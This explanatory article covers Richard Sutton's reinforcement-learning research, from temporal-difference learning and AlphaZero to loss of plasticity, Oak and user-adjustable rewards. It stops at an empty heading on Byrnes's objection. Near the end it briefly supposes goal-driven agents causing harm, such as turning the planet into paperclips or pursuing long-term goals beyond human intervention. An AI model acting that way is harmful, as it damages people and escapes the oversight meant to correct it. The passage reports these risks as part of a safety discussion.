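# Richard Sutton and the reinforcement-learning school on learning from experience

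## Reinforcement learning and the "Bitter Lesson" (to 2019)

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta in Canada, laid its foundations with Andrew Barto, his doctoral supervisor at the University of Massachusetts. The two won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest prize. ACM (2025), the professional society that gives the award, named temporal-difference learning as their most important contribution and said their textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (1998), had been cited more than 75,000 times. Sutton's students in Alberta included David Silver, who later led the work on the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind.

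Sutton's view of intelligence applies well beyond games. He thinks an intelligent agent learns throughout its life from the results of its actions, and that a system which learns mostly from human text and then stops changing is the wrong place to start. Whether he is right depends on whether AI's gains come from learning during use or from training beforehand. The early record of reinforcement learning only partly supports his view.

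The basic idea of reinforcement learning is older than the field. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed teaching machines by reward and punishment, and later that decade Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program that learned by playing itself. According to ACM, little more came of the idea until the early 1980s, when Barto and Sutton, prompted by observations from psychology, began to treat learning from reward as a general problem with its own mathematics.

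### The agent and its four parts

The theory describes everything an agent does as one repeating loop. The agent receives an observation, chooses an action, and then receives from the world a new observation and a reward, which is a number. The agent aims to maximize its total reward over the long run. What counts as reward depends on the problem. In September 2025, Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Richard Sutton* that a chess player's reward is winning the game and that a squirrel's may have to do with getting nuts.

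Sutton's standard agent has four parts. The policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. The value function estimates the total reward to come from a given situation. The perception component works out what situation the agent is in. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (2024), a paper on human irrationality and AI safety, quotes Sutton's definition of this component's output as "a summary of the agent-world interaction so far" that serves the other parts. A chess program hardly needs such a summary, since the board shows nearly everything, but a robot facing a blank wall has to remember which corridor it came down. The fourth part is the world model, which the agent learns and uses to predict what will follow from an action. Reward plays only a small part in learning the model. The agent corrects its predictions by comparing them with what happens after it acts, and it can do this with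 everything it senses.

In supervised learning, by contrast, a person supplies examples with the right answers, and the program learns to reproduce those answers. A reward carries less information than a right answer because it measures how well an action turned out but doesn't show what would have been better. The agent has to find that out by trying other actions, which may earn it less reward.

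A language model begins much closer to the supervised end. In pretraining, the first and largest phase, it predicts the next word or piece of a word in a huge body of human text, and the training procedure adjusts its weights (the numbers inside the network) to make the word the writer actually used more likely. Developers often add reinforcement learning afterwards, as OpenAI did in the second phase of training ChatGPT, with rewards that reflect people's judgements of its replies. Once the public is using the model, its weights normally stay fixed. It can still adapt to its current input, which researchers call in-context learning, but that experience does not change the weights.

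### Learning from the next prediction

In many tasks, the result comes only after a long series of actions. A chess player may make forty moves before the game is decided, and it is hard to tell which of them deserve credit. Sutton (1988) proposed using temporal-difference methods, which learn from the change between one prediction and the next. He used the example of someone who forecasts Saturday's weather on each day of the week. If the chance of rain looks higher on Tuesday than it did on Monday, a temporal-difference method immediately raises its predictions for days like Monday. A conventional method waits until Saturday, then raises or lowers all of the week's predictions depending on whether it rained.

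In symbols, the simplest version of the rule is:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the situation the agent was in and s′ is the one it has just reached. V(s) and V(s′) are its current estimates of the total reward to come from each, and r is the reward it received on the way. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards, with 1 counting them in full. The expression in brackets is the error, which is what the agent now expects minus what it expected a moment ago. The step size α sets how far one error moves the estimate. The arrow means that the result replaces the old V(s).

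For example, a chess program might receive a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, so the value of a position is the chance of winning from there. The program estimates that chance at 0.5, captures a piece, and then estimates it at 0.7. The game goes on, so r = 0. With γ = 1 and α = 0.1, the estimate for the earlier position becomes 0.5 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.7 − 0.5) = 0.52.

The program has learned something before the game ends. When it next passes through a position that leads to this one, that position's estimate will move toward 0.52, and over many games the effect of wins and losses spreads back from the endgame to the opening. The policy learns from the same signal. Sutton told Patel that the rise in the predicted outcome immediately reinforces the move that caused it, so an early step can be rewarded long before a distant goal is reached. He applies the same reasoning to someone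 founding a company that may pay out in ten years. Each sign of progress raises the expected outcome, and that rise acts as a reward now.

The program corrects one guess with another. For the simple case, with a fixed policy and a separate table entry for every situation, mathematicians have proved that the estimates converge on the true values if the step size shrinks in the right way. There is no such general guarantee for large neural networks. Still, the next guess is often more useful for learning than the final result. Suppose the program reaches position A for the first time, goes on to position B and loses, although it has won three quarters of its many earlier games from B. A method that waits for the result scores A as a loss. The temporal-difference rule moves the estimate for A toward 0.75, which is more sensible as long as the chances from B do not depend on how the player got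 there. Sutton claimed that the method therefore uses experience more efficiently, and also that it spreads its computation over time and needs less storage.

### Backgammon, Go and chess

The first big success came in backgammon. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, described a neural network that played both sides of the game. It started with random moves and adjusted its weights after each move using a version of Sutton's rule. Given only the positions of the pieces, it reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games. That roughly matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games and used input features that encoded expert concepts.

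It reached master level only after Tesauro added those same hand-made features to its input. Version 2.1 then played 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, and lost by a single point. Sutton's recollection that the program beat the world's best players slightly overstates this near-even result, and part of the program's strength came from human knowledge.

Computers took another two decades to master Go. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, describes Go as so subtle that nobody found successful rules of thumb for it, which left learning as the only workable approach. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players in 2016 and 2017, first learned from human play. One network was trained by supervised learning on a database of about 30 million positions to predict expert moves. A copy of it then improved by playing earlier versions of itself, and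 a separate value network learned from the results of such games to estimate who would win.

AlphaZero learned without human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules and a network with random weights. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and a number v, its estimate of the final result. Before each move, a search tries out continuations, favouring those the network rates highly, and usually finds a better move than the network would pick alone. Training then shifts the move probabilities toward the search's choices and v toward the actual result of the game, scored −1, 0 or +1. The improved network guides the next round of searches, and the cycle repeats.

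After four hours of training, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program full of hand-tuned knowledge. In a 100-game match it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. At shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, it beat the champion program Elmo by 90 games to 8, with 2 draws. In Go it won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that Silver and colleagues had trained for three days. AlphaGo Zero was an earlier program that had also learned purely from self-play.

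AlphaZero is very strong evidence that trial and error can beat the imitation of experts, but much weaker evidence for an agent that keeps learning in use. It stopped learning when its training ended, and it used a separately trained network for each of its three games. Board games, with known rules and unlimited practice, are also about the easiest setting for such an agent. In the 2025 interview, Sutton recalled that AlphaGo had waited for final outcomes while AlphaZero used temporal-difference learning. However, the published method trains AlphaZero's value estimate on the final result of each game. Predictions about later positions affect play through the search, which averages the network's estimates of the positions it looks ahead to.

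### The argument of the "Bitter Lesson"

In *The Bitter Lesson*, a short blog post dated 13 March, Sutton (2019) drew a general lesson about the history of AI from cases like these. He argued that researchers often try to build their own knowledge into their programs, which always helps in the short term and is satisfying to do. In the long run, however, the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold back further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, scaling up computation through search and learning. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because this approach wins over the one researchers had preferred.

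The underlying reason is the exponential fall in the cost of computing. Computing power stays more or less constant during a single research project, so adding knowledge looks like one of the few ways to improve results. A few years later, far more computing power is available, and the methods that can use it outperform the others.

Sutton's evidence comes from four areas. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with learning by self-play added to search. In speech recognition, statistical systems that did much more computation won a 1970s competition against systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Deep learning later used even less human knowledge and even more computation. In vision, neural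 networks that learn their own features replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and simple shapes.

Only some of this history concerns learning from experience in Sutton's sense. The 1997 chess program hardly learned at all, and the speech and vision systems learned from large collections of human-made examples. The essay therefore makes a case for scale and against hand-building, but it does not show that an agent's own trials are a better source of knowledge than human data, so people could later cite it in favour of ever larger language models.

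Readers have often taken "The Bitter Lesson" to claim more than it does. Sutton grants that prior knowledge helps, and writes that using it and using more computation "need not run counter to each other", though in practice they compete for researchers' time. He also doesn't say that algorithms stop mattering. Search and learning are families of algorithms, and someone has to invent the versions that keep improving as computers grow. He advises researchers to work on methods of discovery and leave the discoveries themselves to the machine. His argument is weaker where it relies on the phrase "in the long run", because he gives no date. If a hand-built system still leads its field, a defender of the essay can always say that it will eventually be overtaken.

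### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) answered within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that the human contribution had moved somewhere Sutton was not counting it. The successes in vision came from convolutional networks, whose designers built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. A network that had to learn this for itself would take many times more training. People also design the network for each problem and collect and label the training images, which Brooks considers just as much a way of building in knowledge as programming it directly.

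Brooks also thought the networks lacked knowledge and perceptual abilities they needed. One network, trained for self-driving cars, read a stop sign with some tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit. He wrote that no human driver would do that, because people know stop signs are red and perceive a surface as having the same colour under different lights.

The rest of Brooks's argument was about resources. Networks needed up to billions of examples where a person needs a handful, only very large companies could pay for the training, and the growth in computing power per chip was slowing. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. His own lesson was to consider everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity.

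The point about hidden design is correct but limited, and Sutton has a good answer to it. His essay names convolution as one of the few things that modern vision systems still build in. Convolution reflects a single fact, that objects can appear anywhere, which applies to every kind of object. Earlier researchers built in far more than that. AlphaZero provides a rough test, because it won at Go, chess and shogi with the same design. Convolutional networks suit Go, where the rules are the same all over the board, but Silver and colleagues noted that they fit chess and shogi less well because pawns move only forward and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. AlphaZero also stopped exploiting the symmetry of the Go board, which its predecessors had done by rotating and reflecting positions. *Learning to Play* credits it as the first program to show that a general method could also be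 a strong one.

Both Sutton and Brooks could cite AlphaZero in their disagreement about cost. It used 5,000 specialised chips to generate its practice games and another 64 to train the networks, which is the kind of expense Brooks had in mind. It also needed far less human work per game than Stockfish had, and Sutton argues that replacing human work with computation becomes more worthwhile every year as computing gets cheaper. Brooks thought this improvement would soon stop, which now looks wrong because companies went on to train far larger networks after 2019. His complaint that such work would move out of the reach of universities has held up well.

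Sutton now claims less for the essay than many of its admirers do. When Patel asked in 2025 whether the lesson would still hold once AI systems were doing the research, Sutton called it "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and said it need not apply to the next 70 years.

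## Why trained networks lose the ability to learn (2019 to 2024)

AlphaZero could stop learning because the rules of chess never change. Sutton thinks an agent in the real world has no such stopping point. He and his former student Khurram Javed call their reason the "big world hypothesis" and set it out in a 2024 paper of that name. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview with both of them, Sutton described the world as "massively more complex than your mind, than any agent". He finds this obvious, since the world contains many other agents with minds of their own. An agent's policy, value function and world model can therefore only be rough approximations. These work best when they suit the part of the world the agent is in, so the agent has to keep adjusting them.

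This is a good argument for some adaptation during use, but it leaves open how much an agent needs and whether its weights have to change, since a language model also adapts to its situation through in-context learning. Javed answered in the same interview with the case of people who lose the internal sense of how their body is positioned. At first they cannot walk, but over two or three years they learn to do it by watching their feet. He thinks AI systems should likewise be able to revise something that has been true for twenty years, and that this takes changes to the weights as well as new context.

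*The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* considers whether a large enough agent would have less need to adapt. It describes a setting in which the agent is part of its environment and is therefore constrained whatever its capacity.

Standard neural networks are bad at this constant adjustment for two reasons. The first is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities when it trains on something new. A household robot with this problem might learn the layout of a new flat and no longer be able to find its way around the old one. Researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting since the late 1980s. The second is loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes less able to learn anything new after long training. A robot with this problem that has moved many times would learn each new layout less well than the last. Psychologists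 saw signs of loss of plasticity in small networks around 2000, but it received much less attention than forgetting.

### Three long experiments

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, tested standard methods for far longer than usual in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). The networks consist of layers of simple units that each add up their weighted inputs and pass on a result. Training uses backpropagation, which works out how each weight contributed to the error and then adjusts it slightly to reduce the error.

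The first experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers took 1,000 classes with 700 pictures each and paired them up to make a long series of tasks. In each task, the network had to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses. It made 250 passes through 1,200 training pictures, took a test on 200 others and moved on to the next pair. The tasks do not get harder over time, so a lasting fall in accuracy means the network is learning less well. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported 89% accuracy on an early task and 77% on the 2,000th. The later score is about the same as that of a linear network, which has no layers of units between input and output and can learn only simple distinctions.

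The second experiment used CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and a more modern network with 18 layers. Training started with five classes and added five more at a time, with 200 passes through the data at each of the 20 stages. The network continued to train on the old classes, so forgetting had little effect on the results. Since the task gets harder as classes are added, Dohare and colleagues compared the network at each stage with a fresh one trained from scratch on the same classes. The earlier training helped up to 40 classes, but after that it increasingly reduced accuracy. With all 100 classes, the network's accuracy was 5% lower than the fresh network's.

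In the third experiment, a simulated ant-like robot with eight joints earned reward for moving forward and lost some for large movements. Every 2 million steps the researchers changed the friction of the floor, so the ant had to adapt how it walked. It learned with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that developers also use to train language models on human feedback. The ant did well until the first change and then got worse and worse.

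The ant also failed when friction was constant. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing in every trial. Dohare and colleagues say this happened because the ant forgot a good way of walking and then could not learn one again. Researchers usually stop such experiments after about 3 million steps, just before performance starts to fall.

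A smaller test approximated the situation that the big world hypothesis describes. A network with five hidden units had to imitate one with 100. It could never match the larger network, so it had to keep tracking the best approximation as the inputs slowly changed. Its error eventually rose with all six types of unit tested.

### What changes inside the network

Only a network's weights change during training, so something about their small random starting values must make learning easy. To find out what, Dohare and colleagues trained networks on 800 versions of MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels in a new way each time. As performance fell, units stopped working, up to a quarter of them by the end. The most common type of unit outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative. If that happens for every picture, no correction reaches its incoming weights and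 the unit is dead. The weights also kept growing, which tends to slow learning.

The remaining units became more alike. The researchers measured this by the effective rank of a layer, exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ), where pₖ is the share of the layer's activity along its k-th independent direction. If 100 units all vary independently and equally, the effective rank is 100. If they all rise and fall together, it is 1, and the network starts the next task with only one usable feature in that layer.

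These changes do not explain everything. Dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, made the loss of plasticity worse but left all of these measures about the same.

### Continual backpropagation

The remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, continual backpropagation, trains the network in the ordinary way but also keeps supplying it with new units. At every step, it updates a usefulness score u for each unit:

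u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's current output, and Σ|w| is the sum of the absolute values of its outgoing weights. A unit scores low if its output is close to zero or its outgoing weights are small. The score is a running average, so a useful unit is not replaced just because its output is near zero for a few steps.

In each layer, the algorithm then replaces a tiny share of the units, starting with the lowest-scoring ones. The replacement rate sets this share. With 500 eligible units and a rate of 0.0001 per step, the algorithm replaces an average of 500 × 0.0001 = 0.05 units per step, or one every 20 steps. The CIFAR-100 experiment used a tenth of that rate, so the algorithm replaced one unit in a 512-unit layer about every 200 steps.

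A new unit gets random incoming weights, as at the start of training. Its outgoing weights are zero, so it doesn't immediately affect the network's output. But this also gives it a score of zero, which would make it the next unit to be replaced. The algorithm therefore protects new units from replacement for a set time, 100 steps in the ImageNet experiment and 1,000 in CIFAR-100. If a unit's output is useful, ordinary training increases its outgoing weights during this period. Sutton calls the approach "generate and test", with random weights generating candidates and backpropagation testing them.

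Continual backpropagation worked in all three experiments. The network kept its accuracy through 5,000 ImageNet tasks and showed no loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100, where it finished at 76% accuracy. The simulated ant kept walking well when training also included a little weight decay.

Weight decay is the simplest of the other remedies. It pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each step to keep the weights from growing. "Shrink and perturb" does the same and adds a little random noise, which can revive dead units. On ImageNet both maintained plasticity, though continual backpropagation scored higher. On the scrambled digits, weight decay only slowed the decline, while shrink and perturb nearly stopped it if the amount of noise was right. For the ant, weight decay had to be so strong that the robot got stuck with a mediocre way of walking. Adam, the default method for setting step sizes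 in much of deep learning, made the decline much worse on the digits and left about 60% of the units dead.

Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent, the gradual correction of errors, cannot sustain plasticity without a random element. Their evidence is mixed. On ImageNet, the network kept improving over at least 5,000 tasks with weight decay, which involves no randomness. The evidence for randomness comes from the other problems, where weight decay alone fell short.

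### A separate step size for every weight

Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that continual backpropagation does not prevent forgetting. The usefulness score reflects only current data, so a unit that mattered for an old task but is idle now may be replaced. Ordinary training also keeps overwriting the weights of the units that survive. The experiments barely tested forgetting, because the ImageNet pairs rarely reappeared and the CIFAR-100 network kept training on its old classes.

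Sutton nevertheless told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" if the network also learns a separate step size for each weight. Most weights would have tiny step sizes, so a new example would hardly touch them, and the few that need to change could move quickly. The idea goes back to the IDBD algorithm (incremental delta-bar-delta), which Sutton (1992), in *Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent*, introduced for a simple linear learner. It updates each weight wᵢ and its step size αᵢ together:

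log αᵢ ← log αᵢ + θ δ xᵢ hᵢ

wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢ δ xᵢ

δ is the prediction error, xᵢ is the weight's input and hᵢ is a fading record of the weight's recent corrections. If the new correction δxᵢ points the same way as the recent ones, the weight has been moving too slowly and its step size grows. If the corrections keep reversing, the step size shrinks. The constant θ sets how fast the step size changes.

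*Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (Degris, Javed and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the effect on a problem from Sutton's original paper. A learner receives 20 random inputs and predicts a weighted sum of them. Fifteen of the true weights are always zero, and the other five are +1 or −1. Every 20 steps, one of those five changes sign. The best learner leaves the fifteen alone and adjusts the five quickly. IDBD learned to do this from the data and did as well as a learner that was given information about which weights change. Adam did slightly worse than plain training with one fixed step size. It scales each step by the typical size of the corrections, which is much the same for all 20 weights, so it gives them all similar step sizes.

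A learner can also learn a separate decay rate for each weight, as Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber (2026) showed in *Learning to Forget*. On the same problem, the average squared error was 3.63 for plain training, 1.49 for IDBD and 1.25 for IDBD with learned decay. The decay rate settled near 0.9 for the irrelevant weights, which erases most of their value at each step, and near 0.02 for the relevant ones, which gives them a memory of about 50 steps.

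Nobody has shown that this prevents forgetting in a large network. Degris and colleagues called practical step-size learning in deep networks "still an open research question". One obstacle is that the best value of θ shifted by five orders of magnitude when they changed the scale of the target weights. *MetaOptimize* (2024), a paper on a broader framework for tuning such settings, adds that the derivation of IDBD overlooks some effects of the changing step sizes. Ramesh and colleagues applied their method only to the last layer of their networks. In one test with images whose labels kept changing, it reached 80.7% accuracy, but a well-chosen fixed decay on that layer reached 80.1%.

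There has been more progress on a related problem, learning from one experience at a time without storing old ones to train on again. In a neural network, where many weights change at once, the same step size may change the prediction far too much or hardly at all. *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026), which Sutton co-wrote, presents a method that first sets how much of the temporal-difference error to remove, then solves for the step size that will approximately do so. Agents using it often performed as well as those that learn from stored experience. The method makes learning steadier, but this does not show whether a network keeps its old knowledge.

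Sutton was more cautious in a May 2026 lecture at MIT on Oak, his proposed agent architecture. He said that Oak depends on reliable continual learning and that "we don't have it yet", according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026).

### Retraining and larger models

Developers who can train a new network from scratch on old and new data together may not need a method for preserving plasticity. Dohare and colleagues accept that this is the usual practice and that it restores plasticity, but they object that it can cost millions of dollars for a large language model. It also discards whatever the old network could have contributed. On the 5,000th ImageNet task, continual backpropagation reached its best accuracy after 10 passes through the data, while a fresh network needed about 125 and ended up slightly less accurate. An agent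 that keeps no record of its past cannot retrain on it, and resetting its network would erase what it had learned.

Retraining is still sensible for a company that has stored its data and releases a new model every so often. Dohare and colleagues expect plasticity to matter little when a network trains once on a large dataset and then on a few smaller ones, as language models usually do. Their remedies may not suit existing models. Javed told Sequoia Capital that developers would have to train a new model from scratch with these algorithms, because the model has to learn its step sizes along with its knowledge.

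Larger networks may also take longer to lose the ability to learn. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) tested this on eight language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting the weights that encode the vocabulary. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in each of eight languages in turn, then started the cycle again. At intervals the researchers copied the model, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and measured how quickly it learned. They then discarded the copy, so Vietnamese was always new to the model.

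At first, more training on other languages made Vietnamese easier to learn. In every model this trend eventually reversed. The turning point came after 6 language blocks, or 30 billion tokens, in the smallest model and after 118 blocks, or 590 billion tokens, in the largest. The researchers fitted a formula to the results:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.827

T is the number of blocks before the decline begins, and P is the number of weights. A model ten times larger trains almost seven times as long before it declines, so size delays the loss but doesn't prevent it. The formula predicts that the decline begins after about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion weights, and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion.

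These predictions extend far beyond the data, since a 7-billion-weight model is 22 times larger than any that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained. But they fit the best evidence from bigger models. Springer and colleagues (2025) found that models with 1 billion weights became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, but found no consistent decline at 7 billion weights after 2 trillion tokens. Three of the smaller models lost plasticity even without abrupt switches between languages, when Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues mixed all eight languages together, as in ordinary pretraining.

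The damage was small, however. The largest model learned Vietnamese more than 1.5% better at its peak than after the first cycle, and the later decline was slight compared with the collapse of the ant. The internal signs from the *Nature* study also did not reliably predict the damage. The model with 12 million weights had the most severe loss of learning ability, yet its share of nearly inactive units stopped rising early. A developer who trains a large model once and later replaces it may never run into the problem, but replacement would not be an option for Sutton's kind of agent, which is supposed to keep learning indefinitely.

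## Designs for agents that learn from experience, and who sets their goals (2022 to 2025)

*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) sets out five to ten years of work toward agents that start out simple, learn continually and plan with a world model they have learned themselves. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the second of the plan's 12 steps is continual learning in deep networks, and that the later half of the steps is about how an agent forms its own abstractions.

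In April 2025, Sutton and David Silver made the case to a wider audience in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They predicted that agents would soon learn mostly from their own interactions with the world, and that this data would eventually far exceed what people have written.

### Beyond human data

Silver and Sutton credit language models with breadth, since one model can write poetry, solve physics problems and summarise legal documents. But they doubt that imitation can take AI far past human ability. In mathematics, coding and science, they write, most of the data good enough to improve a strong model has already been used in training or soon will be. They call the resulting slowdown demonstrable but give no figures for it. They also argue that human data can't contain discoveries nobody has made yet, such as new theorems. Artificial examples from a fixed procedure help only until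 the model outgrows them, they write, whereas an agent's own experience gets harder and more instructive as the agent improves.

The main example in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language a computer can check. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians. Its reinforcement learning algorithm then generated about 100 million more by continually interacting with the proof system. In 2024 AlphaProof became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

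AlphaProof is good evidence that a program can use experience to go beyond human data once that data has given it a start. But it did have that start, and it worked on problems where every attempt could be reliably checked. Silver and Sutton admit that earlier reinforcement-learning systems never moved from simulations with precise rewards to the open-ended problems of real life. Sutton made a similar distinction when he told Patel that mathematics is "more like standard planning", while the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned.

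Silver and Sutton want agents to have long streams of experience. Chatbots of the time usually answered within a short conversation and carried little over to the next. A health assistant connected to a user's wearable devices could follow sleep and exercise for months, and could recommend something that helps only later. The agents would also act on the world directly, by running code, using a computer or operating a telescope, and would observe the results themselves.

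Rewards would also change. Developers often train language models on people's judgements of an answer before anyone has acted on it, as when an expert reads a cake recipe and rates it. A grounded reward comes from the consequences, such as whether the person who ate the cake enjoyed it. Silver and Sutton think that relying on advance judgements limits what an agent can discover, because an expert cannot reward a good idea that he fails to recognise.

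Finally, the agents would not have to reason as people do. An AI trained to imitate human thinking 1,000 years ago might have explained physical events in religious terms, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's physics. People moved past each way of thinking by testing it against the world. An agent could test its own ideas with a world model. For instance, it could predict how a user's heart rate will change after it recommends a gym, then correct the model if the prediction is wrong.

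Silver and Sutton leave open how much of this requires changing the weights. In a footnote, they define reinforcement learning as adapting by trial and error through any means, including in-context learning. Sutton applied a stricter standard in his later remarks on language models.

### The Oak architecture

In August 2025, Sutton presented OaK, short for "options and knowledge", his proposal for building an agent that learns from experience. The abstract, *The OaK Architecture* (Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, 2025), lists three special features: every component learns continually, every weight has its own learned step size, and the agent keeps creating new abstractions.

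Oak's abstractions are built around options. An option is a policy together with a rule for when to stop. For example, "walk to the door" is an option that ends at the door. The knowledge in Oak is what the agent learns about the results of following its options to the end.

In his May 2026 lecture at MIT, Sutton showed a video of a baby exploring its toys and, as The Tech reported, voiced its thoughts as "Can I get that toy's sound to occur again?" An Oak agent in the baby's place would first create a feature, such as a unit in its network that becomes active when it hears the sound. It would then set itself the subtask of making that feature active again. By trial and error, it would learn an option that does this, perhaps reaching for the toy, shaking it and stopping at the sound. Next, it would learn a model of the option, which predicts the situation it will be in afterwards and the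 reward it will collect on the way. Finally, it would use the model to plan, so it could treat "make the sound, then crawl to whoever comes" as two steps instead of hundreds of muscle movements.

New features can build on old ones, so the agent can keep forming higher-level abstractions. To stop features from piling up, the agent ranks them, sets subtasks only for the best and tracks how useful everything has been.

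An agent that cares only about the sound might pull over a lamp to reach the toy. Most earlier methods had this weakness, because their subtasks ignored the agent's main reward. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed subtasks that include it. The option tries to maximize the ordinary reward it collects until it stops, plus a stopping value z:

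z(s) = V(s) + (b − w) × x(s)

Here s is the situation in which the option stops, V(s) is the estimated value of that situation, and x(s) is the strength of the feature there. The weight w is what the feature currently adds to the value estimate, and b is one of the highest values w has had. Suppose the sound is worth 0.1 now but has been worth 0.8 when a parent was nearby to hear it. The formula in effect replaces 0.1 with 0.8. Leaving discounting aside, the option can lose up to 0.8 on the way to making the sound, so it won't pull over a lamp if that means losing 1.

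The bonus lets the agent practise for times when the feature matters more. When a parent comes near, the agent already knows how to make the sound. If the feature's worth never changed, the agent could learn that worth once and would gain nothing from planning with the option.

Sutton, Machado and colleagues illustrated the difference in a small grid with two rooms. The agent starts in one room and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the other. A field lies between the start and the doorway, and each step in it gives a reward of −1, so the best route goes around it. This route is worth 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.84, because each step of delay reduces the value of the final reward by 1%. An option that takes the shortest path to the doorway crosses the field, while the reward-respecting option goes around it.

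The researchers gave accurate models to three planners. One could use only single moves, one also had the reward-respecting option, and one also had the shortest-path option. All three eventually found the best route. Compared with single moves alone, the reward-respecting option made planning much faster, and the shortest-path option made it slower, perhaps because at every square the planner had to consider an extra choice that was rarely worth taking.

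This supports the choice of subtask but gives little evidence about where good features come from, because the researchers picked the doorway themselves. They also showed that an agent can learn its options and models with standard algorithms, though they ran the stages one after another. Oak would have to run them all at once while its features keep changing.

### Which parts of Oak exist

In the August 2025 talk, Sutton divided Oak into eight processes and graded his progress on them. According to a blog summary by galtay, the grades ranged from "seems done" to "lots of ideas, but no specific proposal". Some parts would be finished if continual deep learning and the learning of step sizes worked. The Tech reported that in the MIT lecture he called the lack of reliable continual learning "the principal reason why I can't show you large scale examples". Creating new features from old ones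 was another open problem.

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that no agent in the field had learned a model and then planned with it, though he allowed that someone might find a counterexample. His own paper with Silver cites one, MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learned to play Atari video games, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model. Khurram Javed immediately corrected Sutton's claim, limiting it to models built on abstractions that the agent has discovered for itself.

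Researchers have since come closer to that with Wayfarer, the agent in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), which plays video games with options it discovers itself. Unlike Sutton's reward-respecting options, these are shaped by a reward derived from the agent's representation of the game, before it has seen any informative score. In games that require constant exploration, Wayfarer can stop improving early. Its developers suspect that growing weights gradually shrink its effective step size, a problem similar to the loss of plasticity that Sutton's group had found. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes options as a useful foundation, but a continual agent would still have to learn and revise many of them over its lifetime and coordinate those that overlap in time.

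### Rewards that users can adjust

These designs leave open what goal the agent should pursue. Silver and Sutton list many measurable signals that could serve as rewards, including profit, exam results and carbon dioxide levels. They accept that an agent with one fixed signal would not be the general assistant people want, because that assistant has to take on whatever goal its user sets.

They therefore sketch a scheme with two levels. At the lower level, the agent learns to maximize a reward computed from measured signals. At the upper level, feedback from the user adjusts the computation. For a user who asks to get fitter, a simple version might be:

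reward = a × heart-rate score + b × hours of sleep + c × steps taken

If the agent keeps pushing for longer walks and the user reports exhaustion, the upper level lowers c or raises b. Silver and Sutton would use a neural network instead of this simple sum. They expect a little human feedback to guide a lot of learning, because the measurements keep coming in without anyone judging each action.

They also see an adjustable reward as a safety benefit. Their example is the old thought experiment about an AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and turns the whole planet into them. With an adjustable reward, signs of human concern would change the goal before that happened. They add that an agent that learns in use could notice when it is upsetting people and change its behaviour, and that it could adapt when hardware breaks or society changes. The time that physical experiments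 take might also slow AI's self-improvement. This limit would be weak in mathematics or programming, where an agent can gain experience as fast as its computers run.

The risks they list include lost jobs and greater potential for misuse. People would have fewer opportunities to intervene in an agent that pursues long-term goals on its own, and its reasoning might be harder to interpret if it moves away from human ways of thinking. They write that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

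### Byrnes's objection

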